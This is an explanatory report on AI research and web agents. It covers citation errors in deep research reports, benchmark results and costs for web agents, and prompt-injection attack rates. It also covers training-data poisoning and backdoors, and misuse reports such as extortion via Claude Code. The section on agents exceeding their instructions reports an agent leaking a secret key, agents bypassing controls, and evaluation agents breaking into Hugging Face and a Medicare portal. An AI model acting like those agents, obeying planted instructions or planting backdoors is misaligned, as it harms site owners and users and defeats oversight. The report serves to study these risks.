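More citations don't necessarily make a report better supported. In its original results, *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) found that reports by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research contained an average of 111 citations that the linked page supported, far more than any other system's. But Perplexity had a higher share of accurate citations than either Gemini or OpenAI's Deep Research.

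DRACO, a benchmark from Perplexity, sets 100 tasks based on questions from real users. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each task, covering factual accuracy, breadth and depth, presentation, and citation quality. The total score combines all four, so a system can score well despite poor citations. Anthropic notes that using a different model as the judge can move DRACO scores by 10 to 25 points, although the systems stay in the same order. The scores are therefore useful for ranking systems marked by the same judge, but not for estimating how many of a report's citations are sound.

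A well-written report can have hardly any usable citations. *DREAM* (2026) compared three open-source systems and found that all three scored low on citations. The one built on Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on factual accuracy, writing, reasoning and coverage, but barely cited its sources.

### Invented references

The most basic check on a citation is whether the page exists. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tried to load the web addresses that ten systems from 2025 had cited on DeepResearch Bench. If an address failed, they looked it up in the Wayback Machine, which keeps old copies of web pages. They classed the address as out of date if it had a saved copy and as invented if it didn't.

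Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of the addresses were invented and 5% to 18% didn't load. The method counts a real page as invented if it disappeared before anyone archived it, and misses invented addresses that happen to lead to working pages.

Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent web addresses for their references more often than models that do a quick search, at 10.7% against 4.8%. The comparison includes only two deep research agents. Gemini's invented 13.3% of its addresses and OpenAI's invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight quick-search models. Gemini's agent also supplied most of the addresses, so the average mostly reflects its rate. At 113 addresses per report, it invented about 15 in each, compared with one or two in a report from OpenAI's agent. The two companies' designs seem to matter more than whether the research is "deep". Rao and colleagues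 suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has opened, but they couldn't see inside either system.

This error is easy to fix by letting models check addresses before they submit their answers. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests whether an address works, and let them correct their answers. The share of addresses that failed to load fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the same checks but kept proposing addresses that had already failed, and 7.5% of its final addresses did not load.

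The program can't check whether a working page supports the claim that cites it. A link to a health ministry's home page would pass, no matter what figure the report cited it for.

### Where errors enter a report

In most open-source deep research systems, several agents work on each report. Searchers open pages and extract or summarise the useful parts. Researchers turn that material into notes with citations. An orchestrator plans the work and assembles the notes into the report. Each handover can lose a fact or separate it from its source.

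Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through the top three open-source systems of this kind on DeepResearch Bench in May 2026: MS-Agent, TrajectoryKit and Nvidia's AI-Q. For 20 tasks, they first measured citation recall, the share of claims needing a citation that had one supporting them. (Elsewhere in this report, recall means something different.) Citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

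They then worked backwards from each unsupported sentence. A judge model compared the sentence with everything the orchestrator had received. If the orchestrator had reported its input correctly, the judge next checked the agent that had supplied it, and so on towards the original page.

Hirsch and colleagues traced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator, although it made mistakes in only 31% of the sentences they sampled, compared with 71% for the researcher agents. One reason is that many of the researcher agents' notes never reach the report, while everything in the report passes through the orchestrator. The method also works backwards from the report and stops at the first fault it finds. If a sentence was already wrong in the notes and the orchestrator then made another mistake with it, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator. The 84.7% is therefore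 a good guide to where a final check would catch errors, but it probably overstates how many errors a perfect orchestrator would prevent.

Most of the orchestrator's errors were citation failures, in which it dropped a source, cited only some of the sources a sentence needed, or used a note that had no source. About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were more serious, because the agent's input didn't support the claim. By these figures, about 41 of every 100 claims that need a citation lack proper support, and roughly 13 of those go beyond the agent's input. The other 28 may well be true, but a reader can't confirm them from the links.

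TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, made different errors. About 95% were unsupported claims, and it often cited a source for an exact statistic that the source didn't contain. Its reports still scored about as well for quality as MS-Agent's, so a reader judging by the prose would have had no sign of these errors.

The agents were most reliable when they worked from one document at a time. AI-Q's extracts from single pages were faulty only 4% of the time, compared with 62% for its summaries of all the pages returned by a search. Hirsch and colleagues therefore gave the orchestrator the extracts instead of the researchers' notes, and the share of claims with proper support rose from 64.5% to 69.7% on a larger set of 50 tasks. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information had almost the same effect. The size of these gains is uncertain because each figure has a standard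 error of three to four points. The judge also matched human verdicts on only 76% of a sample of 50 sentences.

These results are for open-source systems, and commercial ones may do better.

### Why a short answer is easier than a balanced report

An agent looking for one fact can test its guesses. If it suspects that the football match was Ireland against Romania, it can look up the referee, the cards and the substitutions, and a wrong guess will soon fail to match one of the clues. Mistakes along the way use time and tokens but don't affect the answer. In a report, the mistakes remain in the text, so, as with the news answers, even a low error rate per claim can leave an error in most long reports.

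Balance is harder still, because sources disagree and the question doesn't specify which to believe. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, an agent had to find evidence on whether an airport with 500,000 passengers a year has a measurable effect on its region. One search result gave $295 million as direct spending at one American airport, but the agent's report gave $153 million without mentioning the conflict. The report quoted rates of 0.0114 and 0.005 jobs per seat, which would give 5,700 or 2,500 jobs for 500,000 seats, but its own figure was 1,560. It also gave precise numbers from several studies the agent had failed to open. But the report stayed on topic and presented evidence on both sides, so it would have looked balanced to someone who didn't check.

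Long reports also give an agent more chances to lose track of the task. Yu and colleagues found that a system built on GPT-5 drifted from the user's instructions in 51 of 100 reports. One built on Step-3.5-Flash rarely did so, but it filled gaps with unsupported material in 80 reports.

Developers find reports harder to improve for a related reason. A computer can check short answers against the correct ones thousands of times a day, so it is easy to train a model on such questions and measure its progress, but reports cannot be checked this way. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) reviews the benchmarks for open-ended research and concludes that they all use subjective measures, which depend on the benchmark creators' experience and knowledge of the field. A model trained to score well on such measures may learn to write reports that only look thorough.

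A policy analyst who wants a fair summary of a dispute has to check an agent's report claim by claim. Someone trying to find out who runs an anonymous account needs the agent to produce only one correct name, and can often test a guess against the account's posts.

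## What agents can do on websites

In tests, the best agents now complete nearly all short tasks on websites but fail about half of the longer ones. Unlike searching, booking a table or filing an insurance claim changes a website's records, and a mistake can be hard to undo.

### From page to click

An agent needs a description of a page to act on it. *WebFovea* (2026) distinguishes two main designs. DOM-based agents, named after the browser's internal outline of a page, receive the page as text. Software numbers the links, buttons and boxes in that text, so the model can answer with something like "click 14". Vision-based agents receive a screenshot and answer with coordinates, such as 640 pixels across and 410 down. After each click or entry, the model receives the changed page.

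An agent can check its work by reading how the page changed after it acted. For example, if it was asked to book a table for Friday and the confirmation page shows Thursday, it can go back and correct the date. It will book the wrong night if it assumes the click worked and doesn't compare the page with the request.

Screenshots can also go out of date before the agent acts. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of long computer tasks, includes a booking site with a pop-up that keeps moving. Agents found the close button in the screenshot, but it had moved by the time they clicked.

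### How errors compound

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any wrong step ruins the task, it has a 90% chance of completing a task of 10 steps, about 60% for 50 steps and 4% for 318 steps. Claude Opus 4.7 took an average of 318 actions per task in OSWorld 2.0. It completed 13.9% of those tasks, which would correspond to getting each step right 99.4% of the time.

Agents complete long tasks much more often if they check their steps. Suppose the agent notices 90% of its wrong steps and retries each of those once, with the same 99% chance of success. About 0.11% of steps remain wrong, and the 50-step task succeeds about 95% of the time. If the agent notices only half of its wrong steps, the task succeeds 78% of the time.

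This assumes that the agent can undo a wrong step and that earlier failures don't affect a retry. But an agent can't take back a payment, and a site that has blocked it once will probably block it again. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results for a test of short computer tasks, suggests how much retrying helps. Having software choose the best of ten attempts raised one agent's score from 62.6% to 69.9%. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of the ten would have succeeded on nearly every task. Either the attempts tended to fail on the same tasks, or the software often chose a failed attempt over a successful one.

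Agents also complete more tasks when they are allowed more steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 42.9% of the same tasks with a limit of 15 steps and 62.9% with a limit of 100, though some of that gain must come from tasks that need more than 15 steps.

Agents spend little effort correcting themselves. In *OSWorld 2.0*, every model spent less than 7% of its effort recovering from errors and repairing them. In one task, a chat message changed the rules for a purchase partway through, but agents often continued with the old plan.

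### Short tasks

The OSU NLP Group, a university research group, maintains Online-Mind2Web, the best-known test of agents on live websites. The test has 300 tasks across 136 popular sites. One task is to find full-time legal jobs in San Diego County that pay at least $4,000 a month. The group sorts the tasks by how many steps a person needed to complete them.

Scores have risen quickly. When *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) introduced the test, most of the recent agents did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024, and the best, OpenAI's Operator, scored 61.3%. By August 2026, an agent called Hark led Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards* with 97.7%. Princeton's *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard, which has stopped adding new models, still lists GPT-5 first with 42.33%, at a cost of $171 for all 300 tasks, or 57 cents each. Princeton warned in October 2026 that some of its listed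 costs are twice the true figure.

People graded Hark's attempts, which matters because automatic judges can give quite different results. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* lists Yutori's agent, Navigator, at 78.7% when people graded it and 64.7% when the benchmark's automatic judge did. That judge's grades match people's about 86% of the time. Another company's 97.0% came from a judge it built itself.

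Older results broken down by task length show that the simple formula overestimates success on long tasks. According to Steel.dev, Claude 3.7 completed 90.4% of easy tasks (up to five steps), 49.0% of medium ones (six to ten) and 32.4% of hard ones. If a typical easy task takes three steps, 90.4% implies a success rate of 96.7% per step, which would give about 76% on an eight-step task. Claude 3.7 scored much lower than that on medium tasks, so the individual steps in longer tasks must also have been harder.

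On OSWorld-Verified, which covers desktop programs as well as the browser, Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% and the top system scored 90.2%. gentic.news gives the human baseline as 72.4%, but that figure comes from the original OSWorld, where tasks take a person about two minutes. The verified version fixed faulty tasks, so people would probably score higher on it too.

### Longer tasks

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to claim expenses by reading a guide, finding receipts in an email account, matching them to bank charges and filling in an old web form. A new email then changes the requirements. Two people completed each task during quality checks, and the designers removed tasks that could not be done, so a careful person should be able to do nearly all of them.

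In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 has since reached 41.7%, according to Anthropic figures reproduced by Tabbit, but OpenAI notes that Anthropic modified the tasks and the grading. These changes may have raised scores by a few points. Anthropic gives Claude Opus 5 a partial score of 75.4%, while OpenAI lists 70.2% under the official settings, on the subset of tasks that work offline.

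The partial score is the average share of checkpoints that an agent passes. Epoch AI says each task has about 27 checkpoints and counts as complete only if the agent passes all of them. Fable 5.1's partial score was 77.9%, so it passed an average of about 62% of the checkpoints in the tasks it failed. A partly correct expense claim may be worse than none, because somebody has to find out which parts are wrong.

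The earlier models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none of those that take more than 163 minutes. Even among tasks that people can do in under half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents, partly because many involve things like moving pop-ups or checking a video by eye.

Tasks that span several sites are also harder. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that completed 76.3% of tasks on a single site and 35.4% of tasks that spanned more than one. If the agent succeeded 76.3% of the time on each of two sites, it would complete about 58% of two-site tasks, so carrying information between sites probably causes additional errors. There were only 48 cross-site tasks, though.

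### Purchases and bookings on live sites

OSWorld 2.0 uses copies of websites, and the copies don't block bots. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 153 everyday tasks across 144 live sites, such as placing an order, booking an appointment or applying for a job. A person completed each task first. When an agent tried to submit its order or application, software recorded the request and stopped it from reaching the site.

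Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on ClawBench, completing 33.3% of the tasks. All eight models failed the same 68 tasks. GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%, although OpenAI had reported 93.0% for it on Online-Mind2Web. The two tests used different software to control the browser. GPT-5.4 took an average of only 13 actions per ClawBench task, which suggests that it often gave up early. The tasks also differ, since Zhang and colleagues classify Online-Mind2Web as read-only, while every ClawBench task ends in a commitment.

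Six of the eight models often reached the last confirmation page but did not press the button. Some of this may be by design. OpenAI says its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, waits for the user's input on consequential decisions. That is sensible in an assistant, but a test like this one counts it as a failure.

Other attempts got stuck at anti-bot checks. Failed runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a median of 120 actions, compared with 64 for successful ones, because agents kept trying things that didn't work. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that a failure on a live site can reflect the agent's limits, the site's restrictions or both. ClawBench's 33.3% is therefore a fair guide to what a user would have got in April 2026, but it understates what the models could do on sites that allowed agents.

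The most recent results come from *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on 77 everyday tasks on the live web, such as comparing products or planning a trip. The agents didn't buy anything, but they had to deliver work that a person could use. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place, each passing 54.55% of the tasks and taking seven to eight minutes on average. With so few tasks, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way.

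Agents often missed what a request implied. One user wanted to buy a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, and rent it out for short stays, and asked for a quick market check. GPT-6 Sol did not look up whether local rules allow such rentals. Stronger models also tended to add details that the cited page didn't contain, which also weakens deep research reports.

The results also went out of date. When Huang and colleagues graded them again 30 days later, the average score had fallen from 69.0% to 61.4% because prices and other details on the cited pages had changed.

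### The cost of a completed task

Dividing the cost of an attempt by the success rate gives the average cost of each success.

| Test and model | Tasks completed | Cost per attempt | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| EverydayBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 32.5% | $0.10 | $0.31 |
| ClawBench, GLM-5 | 24.2% | $0.64 | $2.64 |
| ClawBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | $7.51 | $23 |
| OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | $25.50 | $196 |
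| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | $72.40 | $351 |

Acting costs far more than reading. One attempt by Claude Opus 4.8 at an OSWorld 2.0 task cost more than having GPT-6 Luna read 300,000 news articles. Each action sends the model another view of the page, so token use grows quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used an average of 5.5 million tokens per ClawBench task.

A person paid $45 an hour could do the median task for the same $72.40, and would usually finish it. Prices have fallen since June and newer models complete more tasks, so agents probably compare better now. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra needs about 40 minutes for an OSWorld 2.0 task, down from 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra gets a higher partial score.

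The last column leaves out the cost of checking results, which can exceed the cost of the model, as it can in bulk reading. If checking each result took five minutes at $15 an hour, a usable result from GPT-5.6 Luna on EverydayBench would cost about $4 instead of 31 cents.

Higher effort settings improve results, but unevenly. Going from the lowest to the highest setting raised GPT-6 Sol's pass rate from 29.9% to 45.5% and multiplied the cost by five. The agent program that runs the model also affects results. At the same effort setting, GPT-5.6 Luna passed between 13% and 22% of the tasks across three agent programs.

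### How much people use agents

HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) found that traffic from AI agents and the browsers built around them grew by 7,851% in 2025, or nearly 80-fold, from a very small base. In December 2025 agents still made up only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic, compared with 74% for training crawlers and 24% for scrapers that fetch pages for immediate use. AI-driven traffic is itself only part of all bot traffic.

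Most of the agents' activity was browsing. Product and search pages received 77% of it, account pages 8.8%, login pages 5% and checkout pages 2.3%. HUMAN Security takes the checkout visits as evidence that agents now complete purchases by themselves. That is plausible, but an agent can visit a checkout page without buying anything, and given the ClawBench results, many may well have done so.

These figures cover only customers of HUMAN Security, which sells protection against bots. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) puts that customer base at around 1,200 organisations. Retail, media and travel sites received 94% of the agent traffic the company observed, so the data is weak evidence about forums, government services or small websites.

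Its counts also depend partly on how visitors identify themselves. The company found that many requests labelled as coming from well-known AI bots did not come from the machines of the companies that run those bots. Agents miscounted as people are harder to spot. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that agents which imitate human behaviour routinely get past traditional filters. An agent working through a person's own browser could easily be counted as that person, so the true share may well be higher than 1.7%.

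In the same article, the research firm PitchBook estimates that agents still handle only about 1% of the $20 trillion of work that people could plausibly give them. Its analyst Rudy Yang attributes the low share to unsolved problems with payments and liability.

### Tailored messages

An agent that fails too often to be a good assistant can still succeed often enough to be useful to an attacker. If it fails four times in five, it is a poor way to file a single expense claim, but an attacker who uses it to target 1,000 strangers still reaches 200 of them and may lose very little from the failures.

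*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI system that gathered public information about volunteers and wrote each of them a phishing email designed to get them to click a link. 54% of recipients clicked, the same rate as for emails written by human experts. The rate was 56% for AI emails that a person had checked and improved, and 12% for generic phishing emails.

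The experiment had only 101 participants, about 25 in each group, so the 54% could be off by 20 points in either direction. The gap between tailored and generic emails is still too large to be due to chance. But the experts' emails worked as well as the AI's, so the model lowers the cost of tailored emails without making them more persuasive. The information the model gathered was accurate and useful for 88% of the participants and wrong for 4%. A click is only the first step in a fraud, and the study didn't measure how many people would have gone on to give away a password or money.

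The models in that study are two years old. Agents have since become much better at finding obscure facts and cheaper to run, so their research on each target has probably improved. A higher click rate is less certain, because people may have grown more suspicious of well-written messages.

### Reports of misuse

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them, with some ransom demands above $500,000. That November it described a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude against roughly 30 targets and got into a few of them.

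Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work in the spying campaign. People chose the targets, set up the system and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. They also had to deal with the model's mistakes, since it sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret it had found.

OpenAI gave a more modest assessment in October 2025, saying that the groups it had caught were mostly using AI to do familiar things faster and had not gained new kinds of attack from its models. The two accounts are compatible, because working faster lets a small group attack more targets. Both companies see only what happens on their own services, so neither can say how much misuse involves open-weight models.

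HUMAN Security, which is not one of the developers, examined traffic from publicly exposed installations of OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. It found both ordinary automation and abuse. Some agents were faking visits from social media, and others were probing websites for hidden pages.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

Agents can also do damage without being told to. In *OSWorld 2.0*, one agent published a secret access key along with the code it was asked to upload. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks, for example by extracting data directly from a program instead of using its screens. This is often harmless, but it can also let an agent bypass a control that the owner expected it to go through.

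In the most serious known case, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The independent evaluator METR found in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. A month before the attack, an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not hear of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

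After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. On a separate set of computer tasks OpenAI chose to provoke misbehaviour, Astra's failure rate was 2.4%, compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1. These are a developer's tests of its own product, and Astra's rate of zero on the first doesn't rule out failures in situations that test didn't cover.

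### Where people are still needed

In the misuse that developers have described, people still picked the victims and approved the riskiest moves. For ordinary tasks, people mostly supply permission and proof of identity. ClawBench left out tasks that require a code sent to a phone or a government ID check, so its scores don't show whether agents can get past them. Such checks hinder anyone who wants to run thousands of accounts at once, but reading public pages and sending a message often require neither.

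## How false and planted web content misleads models

Anyone can publish text on the open web, and some people do so to mislead readers. A model that searches the web may repeat a false claim even when it summarises the page accurately. An agent may follow an instruction that someone has planted in a page. A developer's crawler may also collect planted text that changes how a later model behaves.

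### False claims in search results

For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods. They took 15 false stories that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In mid-July 2026 they put the 30 questions to four search engines and six chatbots with web access.

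Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda* that chatbots debunked false stories in about three-quarters of 180 answers. In 12 answers, or 7%, they did not challenge the story. The remaining answers, nearly a fifth, were muddled. Meta AI, for instance, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. It said it couldn't confirm the numbers, but not until the sixth paragraph.

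A search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood, which happened in 18 of 120 searches (15%). Both standards were lenient, because a page of links passed if it had one sound article among several false ones, and a chatbot's answer passed if it raised a doubt anywhere. One of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have raised the search engines' total failures. The test used 15 stories, too few to say how large the chatbots' advantage is.

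The AI summaries above search results debunked most of the stories but did worse than the links below them. There were only 62 summaries. Google's AI Overview debunked most of the stories, while Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than half of the questions and usually failed to debunk the story. Chatbots may do better partly because they can search again and compare sources. When NPR asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT pointed out that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media.

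Google objected that people rarely ask such questions and that many of the failed answers contained useful links. The first point is fair, because the test measures how tools handle propaganda but not how often people come across it.

### The influence of propaganda networks

Some researchers worry that governments are filling the web with false articles that models will repeat. Lawfare argues that what AI absorbs and repeats is now a greater threat than what it creates. NewsGuard's earlier audits support this concern. Axios reported that in 2024, chatbots stated a false story as fact in 152 of 570 responses and repeated it with a disclaimer in another 29. All the stories came from a Russian network of 167 websites, some of which posed as American local newspapers. Excluding the 144 times they declined to answer, the chatbots repeated the false story, with or without a disclaimer, in over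 40% of responses.

By 2025 the chatbots had web search and answered every question. NewsGuard found that search improved some answers but made chatbots more likely to repeat falsehoods about breaking news (Axios, *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation*, 2025). Some also confused established publications with Russian imitations of them.

The 2026 results are less alarming. In NPR's test, AI answers generally cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines linked to them, so the networks don't seem to influence AI more than they influence search engines. Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed than when it succeeded. These sources may have misled it, or a shortage of other sources may explain both the failures and the citations.

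Gaps in coverage probably explain much of the evidence on both sides. Abu-Fadel reports that Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers found that models rejected 93% of the false stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76% of the others. Fact-checkers tend to choose prominent stories, which also attract ordinary reporting, so the fact-checks may not explain the whole difference. NewsGuard had checked every story in NPR's test, so chatbots may do worse on more obscure ones. Propaganda seems to mislead models mainly where there is little reliable coverage. There is much less evidence that a large volume of propaganda can outweigh good coverage.

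A state that controls its press can create such a gap. NPR cites a study in *Nature* in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government in Chinese than in English. The researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. NPR asked its questions only in English, so its results may not hold for people in those countries.

AI also makes propaganda cheaper to produce, and NPR says at least one pro-Kremlin site has published more articles as a result. But running a whole campaign still takes people. Anthropic tested a version of Claude Opus 5 that was not trained to refuse harmful requests, and judged that the model would need substantial human direction for many steps of a real influence campaign.

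### Text that agents mistake for instructions

Prompt injection is text placed in a page or message that a model mistakes for an instruction. It can work because the user's request and the pages an agent opens share one context window. In Anthropic's example, a user asks an agent to summarise an email that contains hidden instructions to send out the company's recent internal messages. The risk is greatest when an agent can see private data and also take actions. A single planted page can affect any agent that opens it, so the attacker doesn't have to pick a victim.

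In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported how often such attacks worked on its models in a browser. Professional testers attacked the models in 129 scenarios and had ten attempts at each. The table gives the results with extended reasoning turned on.

| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios with any success, no safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards |
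|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |

An attack has to get past two safeguards that are separate from the model. One checks incoming text for anything that looks like a planted instruction, and the other blocks dangerous actions before they happen. Even so, zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2%, and a new kind of attack might do better than those tested.

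More capable models aren't necessarily harder to fool. Without safeguards, Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, followed planted instructions about 30 times as often as the mid-range Sonnet 5.

Models have quickly become better at resisting attacks. In February 2026, attackers given 200 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of computer-use tests without safeguards and 57.1% with them, according to VentureBeat. In Anthropic's July test, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in one of 14 scenarios, with or without safeguards. The two tests were probably much the same, because the February percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14.

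OpenAI reports a similar improvement. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, indirect attacks (those hidden in material that an agent reads) succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the newer model resisted 99.79% of attacks, so 0.21% succeeded. But OpenAI generates the test attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and uses the same approach to train its models to resist, so Astra may be weaker against attacks that don't resemble GPT-Red's.

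An automated attacker can also find weaknesses that people miss. OpenAI found that GPT-Red, an automated attacker, succeeded against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human testers succeeded in 13%.

To compare models from different companies, Anthropic used a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes and several developers. It contains 1,130 attacks that had worked on more than one model. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0% and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna in 43.9%. But in OpenAI's test, Luna was slightly more resistant than Sol, at 2.94%. Because the two tests disagree about which model is safer, neither test's figures can be taken as the chance of a successful attack in ordinary use.

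Independent tests have found weaknesses in the browsers as well as the models. Browsers normally stop one website from reading a user's data on another, so a recipe site can't read the user's email. In early 2026, researchers at the University of Washington tested seven browsers with built-in agents. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) reports that in four of them, an instruction planted on one page could get around this rule through the agent. The tests predate the models in the table, but a better model doesn't change what the browser lets an agent access.

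Security companies still find attacks that work. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks, reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

Developers' tests are harsher than ordinary browsing in one respect, because attackers in the tests can practise on the scenarios and try repeatedly. Real attackers usually can't do this without risking detection, but they can reach many more agents. If 100,000 agents opened a planted page and 0.2% followed its instructions, the attacker would have 200 victims.

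### Text planted in training data

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the success of a poisoning attack depends more on the number of planted documents than on their share of the training data. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would mean planting an impractical amount of text.

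Researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training text. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that would make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise. The backdoor didn't work with 100 documents, but it worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

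Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. The models were also small by current standards. Essential AI's web collection alone has over 90 times as many tokens as the largest model was trained on.

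*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) later showed that a model's sensitivity to planted text depends on its size and how far along it is in training, so 250 is not a universal threshold.

An attacker must also get the text into the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated planting comments on other people's websites to estimate how often they would get in. They found comment sections on 3.4% of some 182,000 pages from Common Crawl. Software that extracts a page's main text kept 72% of the simulated comments, and 5.5% of those then passed the quality filters. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 planted documents into the data. Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could reach that many pages.

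Researchers planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and then trained the models as assistants on clean examples. The smallest model kept about 40% of the resulting bias, while one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite relationship with model size. They planted text that made an agent take a harmful action when a certain cue appeared. The backdoor survived training on clean data to make the model an assistant, and it worked more often in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had 4 billion parameters. When planted text made up 0.1% of the training data, the largest model took the action at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test requests containing the most effective cue. Some effect remained when planted text made up only one part in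 200,000 of the data. That was about 500,000 tokens, not much more than Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained.

The two results may differ because a backdoor depends on a cue that is absent from later training, so nothing corrects it, while a general preference for Boeing can be offset by all the other text about aircraft in the training data. If so, planted text is more dangerous when used to hide a specific behaviour in a model than when used to change its opinions.

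### AI-written pages and repeated claims

In July 2026, 10% of English web pages sampled from Common Crawl showed significant signs that AI had written or edited them, according to *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026). The Pew Research Center study used Open Pangram, a model that detects AI writing, to check 490,000 pages, 10,000 from each of 49 Common Crawl archives. In the 2026 archives, the rate was about 9% for .com addresses and 1% for .edu and .gov.

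Among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the July figure was 35%. This figure is less certain because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and those pages aren't a random sample. The detector also makes mistakes, flagging about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, when people must have written nearly all pages. Pew Research Center checked about 62,000 pages with a commercial detector, and the two detectors' results matched on 96% of them.

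A more recent estimate is much higher. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied 5.1 million pages in all languages and estimated that 24% contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. They excluded pages with less than 500 characters of main text and corrected for AI writing that the detectors missed, which probably explains much of the gap with Pew's 10%. Including other languages can't explain the gap, since AI text is more common on English pages.

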